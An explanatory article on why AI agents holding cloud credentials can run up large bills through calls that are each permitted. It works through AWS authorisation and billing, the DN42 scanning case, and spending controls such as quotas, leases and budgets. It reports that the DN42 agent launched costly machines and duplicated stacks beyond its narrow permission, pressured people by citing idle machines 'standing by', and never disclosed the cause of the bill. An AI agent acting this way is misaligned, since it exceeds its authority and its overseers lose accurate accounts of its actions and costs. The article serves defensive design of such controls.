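# Runaway cloud spending by AI agents: why permitted calls add up and how to limit the bill

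## How a cloud credential turns into a bill

Runaway cloud spending occurs when an AI agent runs up a large bill on its operator's account through permitted requests. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and pays for what it uses. The bill can build up without any theft or break-in, because the agent holds a valid key that authorises its requests, and the provider supplies the machines and charges for them.

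Cloud providers rent out computers, storage and software over the internet, and mostly charge customers after they have used them. A customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest provider, first opens an account, and AWS bills that account for everything the customer rents through it. Inside the account, the customer creates identities, which are named users or roles that programs can take on. Each identity has permissions that list the operations it may carry out and the resources it may touch. A cloud credential is a key or token that lets its holder call AWS's interfaces as a given identity. AWS also groups its data centres by location into regions, such as Northern Virginia and Frankfurt.

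Operators give agents credentials because agents can't do much of the work without them. An agent that can call the cloud provider can put a web application it has written online, read the logs when it breaks and enlarge the database. Otherwise a person has to copy commands from a chat window into a terminal. In May 2026 AWS released a server that connects agents to its services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to outside tools. One of the server's tools can carry out any of more than 15,000 AWS operations with the user's existing credentials. Another lets the agent write and run a short script that chains many calls together. A month later AWS (2026) let agents work across several accounts and roles in a single session. Previously the user had to stop the session and change credentials by hand.

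An operator can limit an agent on this server to read-only operations while keeping wider permissions for the human user. That works for an agent that answers questions about an account, but one that builds things needs write access, and the operator has to decide how much to allow. Letting the agent draft its own permissions is a poor solution, since AWS itself says that coding agents without current documentation write policies "far broader than necessary".

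### From a tool call to a running machine

Suppose an operator tells a coding agent to measure how fast a data-processing program runs on a large machine. The agent's model has a list of tools with descriptions. It chooses the AWS tool and writes, as text, the operation RunInstances and the type and number of machines. RunInstances launches virtual machines, which are shares of a physical server that each behave like a separate computer. AWS calls them instances and rents them out through a service called EC2. The program around the model turns the model's text into a request.

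Next the tool signs the request. According to AWS, the software puts the request into a standard form, uses the credential to calculate a signature from it, and attaches the signature as a header. When the request arrives, AWS repeats the calculation, and a match shows that the sender holds the credential. AWS's command-line program and programming libraries sign requests automatically, so neither the model nor the operator has to think about it.

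AWS then checks the identity's permissions. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, the permission service, Identity and Access Management (IAM), collects the operation, the resource, the identity with its policies, and circumstances such as the network address and the time. It compares these with every policy that applies. IAM denies the request unless a policy explicitly allows the operation, and an explicit denial overrides any number of policies that allow it. If the organisation has set an outer limit on what its accounts may do, that limit must also permit the request. IAM decides on each request separately, which is why the term per-call authorisation fits. The information it collects does not include a price or the amount the account has already spent.

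The launch request also contains little information about cost. According to AWS's *RunInstances* reference page, the caller must give a minimum and a maximum number of machines. If AWS has too little capacity for the maximum, it launches as many as it can above the minimum. The caller may also set an option called DryRun, which checks permission without launching anything. The reply contains no cost estimate, so an agent that tests its request this way learns only whether it has permission to launch.

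Once AWS accepts the request, the machine spends a short time in a "pending" state, which is free, and then enters the "running" state, when billing starts. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*, AWS bills for each second the machine runs, with a one-minute minimum, even if it sits idle and nobody connects to it. An ordinary launch request sets no end time, so billing continues until a person or program stops the machine or terminates it, which permanently deletes it.

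Stopping a machine and terminating it have different effects on the bill. A stopped machine incurs no computing charges, but the customer still pays for its disks and for any fixed public address reserved for it. Terminating a machine deletes the disk that holds the operating system by default, but keeps the others. If a program shuts the machine down from the inside, the machine is stopped by default, not terminated. An agent can therefore report that it has shut everything down while the customer continues to pay a smaller amount for disks and reserved addresses.

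Operators see the cost of an agent's actions only after a delay. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, AWS's activity log records a launch within minutes, but the charge appears in the billing data about a day later. AWS says it refreshes Cost Explorer, its tool for viewing costs, at least once every 24 hours, though some data may take longer. In the example, the agent could launch the machine, time the program, write up its findings and end its session before anyone could look up the cost of the test.

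### Charges by time, by quantity and by request

Virtual machines are the clearest example of charging by time held. Load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over several machines, are billed similarly. AWS charges for each hour that a load balancer exists, counts part of an hour as a full hour, and adds a charge for the capacity used. CloudZero, which sells cost-management software, puts the hourly charge at $0.0225, or $16.43 over a 730-hour month.

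Cloud providers charge for data that leaves their network, known as egress, by the amount sent. AWS gives each customer 100 gigabytes a month free and then charges by the gigabyte, at rates that fall as the volume grows, according to its *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*. CostBench's *AWS Elastic Load Balancing (ALB/NLB) Pricing Calculator 2026*, a third-party price tracker, lists egress at $0.05 and $0.09 per gigabyte. A machine sending a steady gigabit per second sends 450 gigabytes an hour, which costs $40.50 at the higher rate, many times what the machine itself is likely to cost. Storage is also charged by the gigabyte, but that charge recurs for as long as the customer keeps the data.

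AWS Lambda runs small pieces of code, called functions, on demand, so the customer doesn't need to rent a machine. AWS charges for the number of requests and for how long the code runs, weighted by the memory it has. In an older example from AWS, an app's users call a function 60 million times a month, and each call runs for 28 milliseconds. At the example's rates, the requests cost $12 a month ($0.20 per million) and the running time adds about $28. Providers also charge for each call to a language model they host, at a price that depends on how much text goes in and comes out. A single call rarely costs much, but the bill grows with the number of calls, and an agent caught in a loop can make a great many.

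If the operator kills the agent's process, the agent makes no more calls and the charges for its calls end. But the machines and load balancers it created run separately on the provider's side, so they keep running and adding charges. The machines also keep sending any data they were already sending to the internet.

### Why a launch has no fixed price

For a machine, the arithmetic is simple:

cost = number of machines × price per hour × hours held

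The launch request settles the first two factors. The third depends on something that has not happened yet.

The agent that needed a large machine for its speed test might pick an m7g.12xlarge, which has 48 virtual processors (vCPUs). *AWS m7g.12xlarge Price*, from the price tracker Holori, listed it at $1.9584 an hour in Northern Virginia at the end of August 2026. The launch costs about 3 cents if the agent terminates the machine within a minute, and $1.96 if it takes an hour. If the agent leaves it running until the operator notices the next day, the cost is $47, and after a month it is about $1,430. Nobody can price the launch request when it is sent, because the request is the same in every case and the cost depends on whether and when the agent makes a second call to terminate the machine.

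At launch, the provider can know the spend rate, meaning the money being charged per hour at a given moment. The agent controls that rate through the two values in its request, the machine type and the count. Raising the count from one to ten brings the cost of the forgotten month to about $14,300. The machine type matters just as much. In a related family, the smallest machine has one vCPU and the m8g.48xlarge has 192, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 M8g Instances*. Holori's *AWS m8g.48xlarge Price* lists the larger machine at $8.617 an hour in April 2026, so ten of them cost roughly $62,900 for a month. This launch differs from the 3-cent one only in the machine type, the count and the agent's failure to clean up.

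### Quotas, rate limits and templates

Two kinds of limit apply to launches even if the operator sets nothing up. One is a quota, which limits how much of a resource an account may hold at once. AWS sets quotas separately for each region and, for machines at the ordinary price, counts them in vCPUs. According to AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, a quota of 256 vCPUs allows 32 machines with 8 vCPUs each, or 16 machines with 16. The defaults can be very low. In the edition of that page for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, an account starts with 5 vCPUs for standard machines and none for machines with graphics processors, so a new account there could not launch the 48-vCPU machine in the example. But AWS raises these quotas automatically as the customer's use grows, and customers can request more. An account that has done serious work for some time will usually have plenty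 of room, and that is the sort of account an operator wants an agent's help with. A quota also doesn't limit how long machines run, so an account with a quota of 256 vCPUs could use all of them for a year.

A rate limit restricts how many requests a caller may make in a given time. AWS has separate rate limits for launch requests and for machines launched, and advises customers who want 500 machines to send five requests for 100 each. These limits protect the provider's systems from bursts, and an agent that launches one more machine every few minutes is unlikely to reach them.

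An infrastructure template is a file from which a cloud provider creates a whole set of resources in one call. On AWS, the service is called CloudFormation and the set of resources is called a stack. A template might describe five machines, two load balancers, a database and the network between them. Engineers like templates because they can recreate a whole system exactly, but this also means an agent can double its spend rate with one short command. If it applies the same file under a new name, the provider creates a second stack alongside the first and starts billing for every resource in it.

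Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure have the same parts under other names, and both also use the words region and quota.

| Part | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Account | Project, with a linked billing account | Subscription |
| Identity for a program | IAM user or role | Service account | Service principal or managed identity |
| Permissions | IAM policy | IAM allow policy | Role assignment |
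| Virtual machine | EC2 instance | Compute Engine instance | Virtual Machine |
| Infrastructure template | CloudFormation | Infrastructure Manager | ARM template or Bicep file |
| View of costs | Cost Explorer | Cloud Billing reports | Cost Management |

### How an agent differs from a script

Engineers have long given cloud credentials to ordinary scripts, and scripts have run up large bills too. But in most scripts, the author specifies the type and number of machines, or a rule for calculating them, before the script runs, so a colleague can read the file and object. An agent chooses the machines while it works, based on how it interprets the task. Given a vague instruction such as "make sure it's fast enough", it might start one small machine or a dozen big ones.

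Agents also handle failure differently from scripts. A typical script stops at an error, or repeats the same step a set number of times and then gives up. An agent passes the error message back to its model, which picks something else to try, perhaps a different machine type, another region, or the same template under a new name. Operators want this persistence because it gets the job done when the first attempt fails. But when an agent mistakes a full or partial success for a failure, it tries again while machines from the earlier attempt are already running. AWS guards against accidental repeats with a token that marks two requests as the same order. If the caller supplies no token, AWS's interface generates a random one, so a new attempt normally counts as a new order.

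A May 2026 case reported by InfoQ shows both differences. An operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist computer network. The agent chose five machines with 48 vCPUs each for the job, plus load balancers and functions, then repeatedly applied its CloudFormation template, duplicating the stack. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to their card.

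## The DN42 scan: a $6,531 bill in about a day

Nearly everything on record about the DN42 case comes from one blog post, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026). It presents the chat logs and the agent's messages, and was published four days after the agent first appeared. Lan Tian is a network engineer who takes part in DN42, so the post is a first-hand account of what the agent and its operator wrote to the members. It relies on the agent and its operator for what happened inside the AWS account.

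DN42 (Decentralized Network 42) is a network whose members link their machines through encrypted connections over the internet and practise the routing techniques that internet providers use. To join, a newcomer follows a registration guide and submits a pull request, a proposed change to shared files that a maintainer can accept or refuse. Another agent had done this correctly about two months earlier, though its network never came online.

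### A request with a deadline

On 9 May 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 opened an issue, a public note to the maintainers, on the site where DN42 keeps its registry. The writer introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user wanted it to join the network and index it. It said its instructions did not let it write code in repositories, and asked an administrator to do the registration. The deadline it gave was the following week, when the AWS key its user had provided would expire.

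The maintainers closed the issue and pointed the agent to the guide. When it replied that it needed its user's explicit permission to write code, somebody told it to ask. It did, and the operator agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), an AI-assisted blog post that retells Lan Tian's account. That permission covered files in a repository, not renting machines.

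Some members worried about the word "index" because it implied a scan of everybody's machines. Scans are fairly common on DN42 and many members don't mind them, but people who run them usually announce them on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep the request rate reasonable. Shortly after 1 p.m. Pacific time, one member was still wondering whether a pull request would ever come.

Later that day, the agent proposed to scan a block of addresses every hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second. The block was so large that no scan of it could finish. Many members ran their part of DN42 on small rented servers, with connections of between 100 megabits and 1 gigabit per second. The agent said its powerful machines would finish each scan quickly, which would keep its data gathering "unobtrusive".

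### Machines on standby

The agent had picked five m8g.12xlarge machines for the scan, each with 48 vCPUs and a 22.5-gigabit connection, plus load balancers and Lambda functions. InfoQ reports that it chose this setup to have spare capacity in case a machine failed. DN42 members and other readers estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the work.

The agent tried to hurry the maintainers by telling them several times that its machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". But the machines had nothing to do yet. DN42 uses private addresses, which an outsider can reach only through a link to an existing member, and nobody had accepted the agent's registration. The agent could have terminated all five machines while it waited for an answer, then relaunched them within minutes.

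Meanwhile, the members had reached what Lan Tian calls a "silent consensus" in the chat channel to waste the agent's AWS money and its tokens, the units of text that model suppliers charge for. They asked it to calculate how long its scan would take and to give them a way to opt out. One result of the opt-out request was a website that assigned participants a "network color" and a "happiness level". One member sent the agent to a tarpit, a site full of generated nonsense meant to bog down any program that reads it. The agent reported that the page contained random words and no feedback it could act on.

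If the agent described all of its machines, they cost the operator about $11 an hour. The operator later reported a bill that averages $272 an hour.

After about 24 hours the operator shut the agent down and wrote on the pull request that "the cost too high and much charges on card". In the same message, the operator asked the maintainers to accept the request anyway and promised a smaller agent with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, reports that an email sent to the DN42 mailing list about an hour later gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and asked for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The members refused, and the operator dropped the request and left the chat.

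The operator later said that AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894. They attributed the bill to the agent's repeated deployments of the same CloudFormation template, each of which had duplicated the machines, load balancers and functions. The agent had never mentioned this cause. DN42 banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people may take part. In the chat logs, the operator concluded that they would need a better agent next time.

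### When a template creates a second stack

Engineers routinely reapply a template to make small changes to a running system. This normally updates the existing stack, but if the caller creates a new stack instead, the template duplicates the resources.

CloudFormation identifies a stack by its name within one account and one region. When the caller asks to update an existing stack, CloudFormation compares the new template with the old one and changes only what differs, so an identical template leaves the bill unchanged. If the caller asks to create a stack under a name already in use, the request fails. Using a new name, or the same name in a different region, creates a complete second set of resources. In *Update the solution*, the instructions for a load-testing product, AWS therefore tells customers with stacks in several regions to update each one separately.

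To duplicate its five machines, then, the agent must have sent requests to create stacks under new names or in new regions. It could also have edited the template to ask for more machines and applied that as an update, but this doesn't fit the operator's description of one template deployed many times. An agent can easily create duplicate stacks by mistake. AWS tells customers to expect a stack for the same load-testing product to take about 15 minutes to create. An agent that checks after two minutes may conclude that the unfinished stack has failed. If it tries again under the same name, it gets an error. If it then changes the name, it avoids the error but creates a second stack, and the operator pays for two sets of machines.

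A stack creation that actually fails is less dangerous, because CloudFormation by default deletes what it built. Outsiders can't tell whether the agent retried in this way. InfoQ and Kelly give no stack names or regions, and the members were only guessing that the machines were in Singapore.

### Does the bill add up?

Holori's April price for the m8g.48xlarge was $8.617 an hour. The m8g.12xlarge is a quarter of the size, and AWS's prices within a family rise in step with size, so it should cost about $2.15 an hour. Five of them for 24 hours come to:

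5 × 24 × $2.154 = $258

This is 4% of $6,531.30. Prices differ between regions, but a price 25% higher would bring the total only to $323. The five machines in the agent's plan can't account for the bill, or even for the reduced bill of $1,894, which is more than seven times their cost for a day.

That leaves $6,273 to account for. The table shows how much of each item would, on its own, cost this much within 24 hours at the prices from the previous section.

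| Item | Price | Amount needed to reach $6,273 |
|---|---|---|
| More m8g.12xlarge machines | $2.154 an hour | 121 machines, or about 24 more copies of the stack |
| Load balancers, hourly charge | $0.0225 an hour | about 11,600 load balancers |
| Egress | $0.05 to $0.09 per gigabyte | 70,000 to 125,000 gigabytes |
| Lambda functions, short calls | about $0.67 per million calls | 9.4 billion calls |

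It is implausible that the bill came from 11,600 load balancers running by accident, or from 9.4 billion function calls in a day, which is about 109,000 every second. Load balancer capacity and longer-running functions may have added something, but most of the money must have gone on machines or egress.

If the money went on machines, the account was running about 126 of them, assuming they all ran for the full 24 hours. If the agent added copies steadily through the day, the average copy ran for only half of it, and the total by the end would have been nearer 250. A new account's starting vCPU quota can be too low for even one machine, but the first stack alone needed 240 vCPUs, and 126 machines need about 6,000. So either the operator's account had a history of heavy use, or somebody had asked for higher quotas, or the agent had spread its stacks over several regions and used part of the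 quota in each. None of the retellings reports the quotas.

The only figure for the number of machines comes from a DN42 member who complained about rogue agents "spinning up 30 aws servers". The member made the remark as a jibe in an argument about donations and could not see the AWS account. Thirty machines would have cost $1,551 for the day, about a quarter of the bill.

Egress could have made up the rest in an hour and a half. At the planned 100 gigabits per second, the machines would have sent 45,000 gigabytes an hour, costing $4,050 at the higher rate. But it is hard to see where the data would have gone, because the agent had no link into DN42 and so could not have been scanning it. The members had thought of this charge, since one section of Lan Tian's post is headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic". Still, InfoQ and Kelly give no figure for data sent, and the operator's explanation mentions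 machines, load balancers and functions but not data.

The agent's own model is another possible cost. If it ran on Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts language models, the tokens that the members wanted to waste would have appeared on the same bill. If it ran elsewhere, the operator had a second bill, which none of the accounts mentions.

### How far to trust the story

The operator is the only source for the total. Kelly points out that outsiders can't readily check the original issue or the donation email, because they are behind a sign-in or missing from the public archive. Kelly also notes that Lan Tian's post gives the bill as $6,531.30 in one place and $6,531.10 in another, which looks like a slip. The timing of the donation email is odder, because it gave a total to the cent about an hour after the shutdown, when AWS's billing data can run a day behind. The operator may have added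 up the charges on their card, since Lan Tian says there were several. In that case the total would leave out the last hours of use, and the true cost would have been higher.

One member suspected fraud early. About an hour and a half after news of the issue reached the chat channel, this member wrote that it did not read much like the work of an agent and that the talk of deadlines "rings my scam bell", but admitted they couldn't see what anyone would gain. A day later the operator asked for cryptocurrency. If the operator had invented the bill to collect donations, that would also explain why the five machines would cost far less than the total. Later readers had doubts too. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* quotes a popular comment on the discussion site Hacker News from someone who could not tell whether the story was real or performance art.

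A fraud, though, would have taken a lot of work for very little return. Whoever was behind it kept up an absurd conversation with a group of hobbyists for a day, asked them for money and gave up when they refused. The operator then said that AWS had cut the bill by 71%, a strange thing to volunteer when hoping for sympathy and donations. The story about the template is also believable, because it makes the operator look careless and describes a mistake that CloudFormation allows and that could produce a bill of this size. A real bill of some thousands of dollars seems more likely than an invented one, but the exact amount, and how it divides between machines and other charges, remain unproven.

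It is also unclear how much the operator knew about the machines. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* says the agent launched them on its own, InfoQ says the agent chose them, and Kelly writes that the agent provisioned the infrastructure for itself. All three rely on Lan Tian's post, though, and the operator had an obvious interest in blaming the agent, especially while negotiating with AWS. Even if the operator never saw the plan, they had given the agent full access and a deadline, and AWS treated the agent's launches as the operator's own.

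It is also unknown whether the operator had set up a budget alert. Kelly rightly concludes that the case shows no effective control was in place, but that it can't show that a particular control failed.

### Where a limit would have stopped it

If the operator's explanation is correct, the agent ran up the bill through a few decisions, and AWS had no reason to block any of them.

| Decision | Why it went through | What would have stopped it |
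|---|---|---|
| The operator gave the agent full access | It was the operator's account | A narrower role that covers only the operations the job needs |
| The agent launched five 48-vCPU machines | The key allowed any machine type | A rule that denies large machines, or a quota below 240 vCPUs |
| It added load balancers and functions | The key covered those services too | Permission for virtual machines only |
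| It created further copies of the stack | Each new name or region counted as a new order | Permission to create one named stack, or a quota of 240 vCPUs with other regions blocked |
| It kept the machines while it waited for approval | Keeping a machine takes no request, so AWS had nothing to check | A lease, meaning a fixed lifetime after which the machine is gone |
| It carried on for a day | No step needed a person's approval | A time limit on the agent, together with a clean-up of its machines |

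Stopping the copies would have saved the most money. With a quota of 240 vCPUs and a single region open, the first stack would have succeeded and the second would have failed because it exceeded the quota. The operator would still have paid for five unneeded machines, but only $258 a day.

A ban on large machines would have worked earlier, at the first launch. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, argues that confining an agent to small machines caps the damage. This is true only if something also limits how many machines it can have. The agent in this case went wrong mainly by deploying the same template repeatedly, and it could have done that just as easily with small machines. The charges would have grown more slowly, though, and the operator might have noticed them in time.

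For the next attempt, the operator proposed a restricted key and a speed limit of 100 megabits per second. The speed limit would have kept egress to 45 gigabytes an hour, or about $97 a day at the higher rate, if it applied to all the machines combined. It would not have limited the number of machines, which depended on what the restricted key allowed. The operator didn't specify the key's permissions.

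The original key's only limit was that it expired the following week. After that, the agent could not have sent any more requests, including requests to terminate what it had built. The machines would have kept running, and five of them left on for a month would have cost about $7,860.

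## Why approving each call does not limit the total

The requests behind the DN42 bill passed AWS's permission check, which worked as designed but could not have limited the bill because per-call authorisation evaluates each request separately. Aggregate spend, the total cost of everything an identity or account has used over a period, depends on all the requests together and on how long the resources they created keep running.

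### One decision and a sum

Let r stand for a request and P for the caller's permissions. Per-call authorisation is a function of these two things:

decision = f(r, P)

The result is either "allow" or "deny". Aggregate spend up to a time T is a sum over every allowed request:

spend(T) = sum of (one-off charge + price per hour × hours held up to T)

The function f does not take earlier requests as input, so while the permissions stay the same, it returns the same result for the thousandth copy of a request as for the first. Suppose f allows a request that costs at least c dollars each time, and the operator wants to spend no more than B dollars. After more than B/c copies, the total exceeds B, and f still allows the next one. If each copy costs $2 and the budget is $100, the fifty-first copy exceeds the budget. The check can keep the total within B only by refusing the request the first time.

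An expiry date on the agent's key, like the one in the DN42 case, doesn't limit the total either, because it doesn't limit how many requests the agent sends before the key expires.

A cap on the size of each request doesn't limit the total either. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the example of a policy that denies any transfer above 10 credits. Software can apply this policy without looking up earlier transfers, but the policy also allows twenty transfers of 10 credits each, for a total of 200. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a trading agent with standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000. A hundred orders at that limit would total $1 million.

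Capping the total requires limits on the number of resources, their price and how long they run. If an agent can launch at most ten machines in all, at no more than $0.10 an hour each, and each machine is deleted after 24 hours, it can spend at most $24 on them. Without the 24-hour limit, the same ten machines cost $720 a month for as long as they run.

### Access control that keeps a record

Most access control evaluates each request on its own. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes the standard methods, which base permissions on a caller's role or attributes, as "stateless" because they evaluate a request at a single moment and don't define how past decisions affect later ones. Modern policy software such as Open Policy Agent and Cedar works the same way. This design is practical because many servers can run the same check without sharing a record, and an engineer can read a policy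 and work out what it allows.

In history-based access control, whether a request is allowed depends on what the requester has already done. For example, in the Chinese Wall model, which David Brewer and Michael Nash published in 1989, a consultant may first open the files of any bank, but may not then open those of a competing bank.

Remembering past requests is still not enough to control cloud spending, because a machine keeps costing money when no new request arrives. The usage control model (UCON), which Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu published in 2004, covers this case. It lets a system keep checking a condition while somebody is using a resource, and the use can change the values that the system checks. For example, a prepaid balance falls as the customer uses the service, and the system can cut the customer off when the balance reaches zero. To control an agent, an operator would need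 both a balance that each request reduces and a check that continues between requests.

Some recent agent designs check money or resources separately from permission. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system for running long-lived agents, an action needs both permission and room in a budget. The budgets cover things such as model calls, data volumes and processor time, but Zhang warns that they don't measure what a provider will charge. Tracking a balance also creates a problem when several agents act at once, because two of them may rely on the same remaining amount. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* treats decisions based on such out-of-date information as the central problem.

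### How the total grows

A single request can lead to a large bill if nobody shuts down what it started. An agent needs permission only once to create a load balancer, which at $0.0225 an hour costs 54 cents a day. Few operators would notice that amount, but over three years it comes to $591, plus charges for capacity.

Repeated requests add up faster when the agent never terminates the machines it launches. Suppose an agent launches one small machine every hour, terminates none of them, and each machine costs $0.10 an hour. After n hours the operator has paid for n(n + 1)/2 machine-hours. The total is 300 machine-hours, or $30, after a day, and 14,196 machine-hours, or about $1,420, after a week. The week involves seven times as many requests as the day but costs about 47 times as much. The hourly charge stops rising only when the account reaches its vCPU quota.

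Calls to a language model can grow in the same way, because an agent's program often sends the whole conversation so far with each new call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input over N calls as:

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

Here P is the length of the starting prompt and T is the average length of a tool result. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and tool results of 1,000, ten calls use 65,000 input tokens and a hundred calls use 5.15 million. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, the cost rises from 20 cents to $15.45. Many suppliers charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers these figures, but the cost still grows faster than the number of calls.

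Some of this cost is necessary to get the work done. In experiments with two model suppliers, Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the full history raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36%. When they deleted the history instead, the agents completed only 2 of the 12 tasks that depended on it. When they compressed it, the agents completed 10 of those tasks with one supplier and 11 with the other.

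Retrying a failed task costs money whenever the failed attempt used paid resources. For example, a half-hour data job on an m8g.12xlarge, at about $2.15 an hour, might always crash at the last step because its output folder doesn't exist. An agent that tries twenty times in ten hours spends about $22 if it terminates the machine after each attempt. If it launches a new machine each time and leaves the old ones running, the operator pays for 105 machine-hours, or $226. The twenty idle machines then cost another $43 an hour in total.

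An agent can also repeat work because it misses a common cause. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, describes an agent that opened an investigation whenever a test job failed. Each investigation was reasonable, but one morning a single infrastructure fault had caused dozens of jobs to fail. If each investigation used $2 of model time, sixty would cost $120 to find one fault.

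With automatic scaling, the agent sends one request that sets a minimum and maximum number of machines. The provider then adds machines as the load rises, without further requests from the agent. A range of 2 to 100 machines at $0.10 an hour each can cost anything from $4.80 to $240 a day.

Functions can set off other functions too. If each call triggers ten more, through three levels, a single outside request produces 1,111 calls. At about $0.67 per million short calls, a million outside requests would cost $744 instead of 67 cents. The security company Forcepoint similarly warns in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* that one simple request to an agent can lead to tens or hundreds of further operations.

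Agents can also pass parts of a job to helper agents. If the operator allows each agent $20, a main agent and its ten helpers can spend $220 in total. If each helper starts ten more, the 111 agents can spend $2,220 without any of them going over its limit. Zhang deals with this by charging each helper's use to the helper and to every agent above it. The system also has to identify each agent reliably. Malhotra points out that an agent that chooses its own name could use up the allowance for "Sachin" and carry on as "Sachin two".

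Other people's traffic can raise the bill without any further request from the agent. For example, an agent can publish a 50-megabyte file with one permitted request. If strangers download it 100,000 times, the account sends 5,000 gigabytes. The first 100 gigabytes are free, and the operator owes $441 for the rest at $0.09 per gigabyte.

Until 2024, AWS could charge customers even for requests it refused. The software engineer Maciej Pocwierz created one storage bucket, a named container for files, and found a bill of over $1,300 two days later. According to Slashdot's *How an Empty S3 Bucket Can Make Your AWS Bill Explode*, the bucket had received nearly 100 million write requests in a single day. Willison (2024), in a post of the same name, explains that a widely used program had the bucket's name as a placeholder, and that AWS charged $5 per million write requests, including those it denied.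 At that price, 100 million requests cost $500, so that day's requests account for only part of the bill.

AWS refunded Pocwierz and then stopped charging customers for access-denied responses to requests from outside their own account or organisation (*Amazon S3 no longer charges for several HTTP error codes*, 2024). It still charges for error responses in some cases, such as when a bucket that hosts a website returns a custom error page (*Billing for Amazon S3 error responses*).

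### Denial of wallet

A denial-of-wallet attack deliberately runs up someone else's cloud bill. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (Dorsett, Mann and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to "economic denial of sustainability", a term the security writer Christofer Hoff coined on his blog in 2008. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends so many requests that a website stops working. A service that scales automatically can absorb the requests, so the site stays up and its owner pays for the extra capacity.

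In *Denial of Wallet*, Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) defined the denial-of-wallet attack for serverless computing, the pay-per-run model behind services such as AWS Lambda. They estimated the cost of a slow attack on a function that shrinks a phone photo, which needs about three seconds and half a gigabyte of memory. If 1,000 computers each called the function 2,000 times an hour, its owner would owe roughly $40,000 after a month, for about 1.4 billion calls costing less than three thousandths of a cent each. They based the estimate on published prices and knew of no recorded attack at the time.

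Each computer in this example sends one request every 1.8 seconds, which could look like ordinary traffic. Kelly and colleagues therefore expected a per-source request limit to miss the attack. A strict limit on the whole service would hold down the bill, but once the service reached it, genuine users would lose access and the attacker would have achieved a denial of service. An operator who limits an agent faces a milder form of this choice, because a limit tight enough to stop a runaway agent may also interrupt a useful job.

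Dorsett and colleagues divide the attacks into three types: a sudden flood of calls, a slow stream that blends into normal use, and a chain in which one function triggers others. A runaway agent can produce any of these patterns by accident, but defences that look for hostile traffic are of little use against it, because its requests come from the operator's own credential and the operator did ask for the work. Of the defences in the review, only spending caps and detection of unusual behaviour apply to all three types. Caps may cut off genuine use, and detection starts only after the behaviour has begun.

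### What a full scan of DN42 would cost

The DN42 agent's plan to scan the network shows how tiny charges can build up. A port scan sends a short message, called a probe, to the numbered ports on each address to find out which services answer. Assume that DN42's addresses under the older internet standard, IPv4, fill the block 172.20.0.0/14. An IPv4 address has 32 bits. The "/14" fixes the first 14 and leaves 18 free, so the block has 2^18, or 262,144, addresses. Each address has 65,536 ports, and a full scan with one probe per port needs:

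262,144 × 65,536 = 17,179,869,184 probes

At an assumed 60 bytes per probe, the scan sends about 1,031 gigabytes. At $0.09 per gigabyte, the egress would cost about $93. Running the scan every hour, as the agent had proposed, would cost about $2,200 a day.

A single probe costs about five billionths of a dollar, so no sensible price limit on individual actions would block it. IAM wouldn't block it either, because IAM checks the request to launch the machine but not the network traffic the machine then sends.

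The total depends heavily on how the agent designs the scan. If it tried only 100 common ports on each address, the egress would cost 14 cents a scan, or $3.40 a day. The total also depends on network speed. At 100 gigabits per second, the full scan takes 82 seconds, so the agent can easily repeat it every hour. At the 100 megabits per second that the operator later proposed, it takes about 23 hours, which rules out hourly scans.

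The newer standard, IPv6, has far larger blocks. Lan Tian's post includes a calculation for scanning one called fd00::/8. The first 8 bits of its 128-bit addresses are fixed and the other 120 are free, so the block contains 2^120, or about 1.3 × 10^36, addresses. A machine sending 100 gigabits per second could make about 208 million probes a second, and would need about 2 × 10^20 years to try a single port on every address. At $0.09 per gigabyte, the egress would cost $97,200 a day. An agent told to continue until the scan is complete would never reach the end of its task.

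None of these figures is the DN42 agent's actual bill, since the agent reportedly never connected to the network.

### Tight permissions, human approval and better models

Tight permissions help, and sometimes they are enough to limit the total. If an agent may only start and stop one existing m8g.12xlarge, its computing charges can't exceed about $52 a day, because the permission fixes both the number of machines and their size. But an agent that builds systems needs to create new resources, and a permission to create a machine usually lets it create more than one.

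Malhotra describes the resulting dilemma for operators, who can only grant a permission or remove it. If they remove it, the agent will eventually need it for a legitimate task and a person will have to step in, but if they leave it in place, the agent can repeat one mistake without limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) raises a related difficulty with least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access it needs. Applying the rule to an agent means accounting for the agent's own decisions, but an operator who writes the permissions in advance doesn't yet know what the agent will decide to build.

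Human approval of every call has a different weakness. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes local violations, which a reviewer can recognise from the proposed call, from cumulative ones, which make sense only in relation to earlier events. The paper deals with data leaks and similar harms, but the distinction fits spending well. Someone reviewing the fortieth request for a small machine has no more information than IAM does, unless the screen also shows the other thirty-nine requests and their combined cost.

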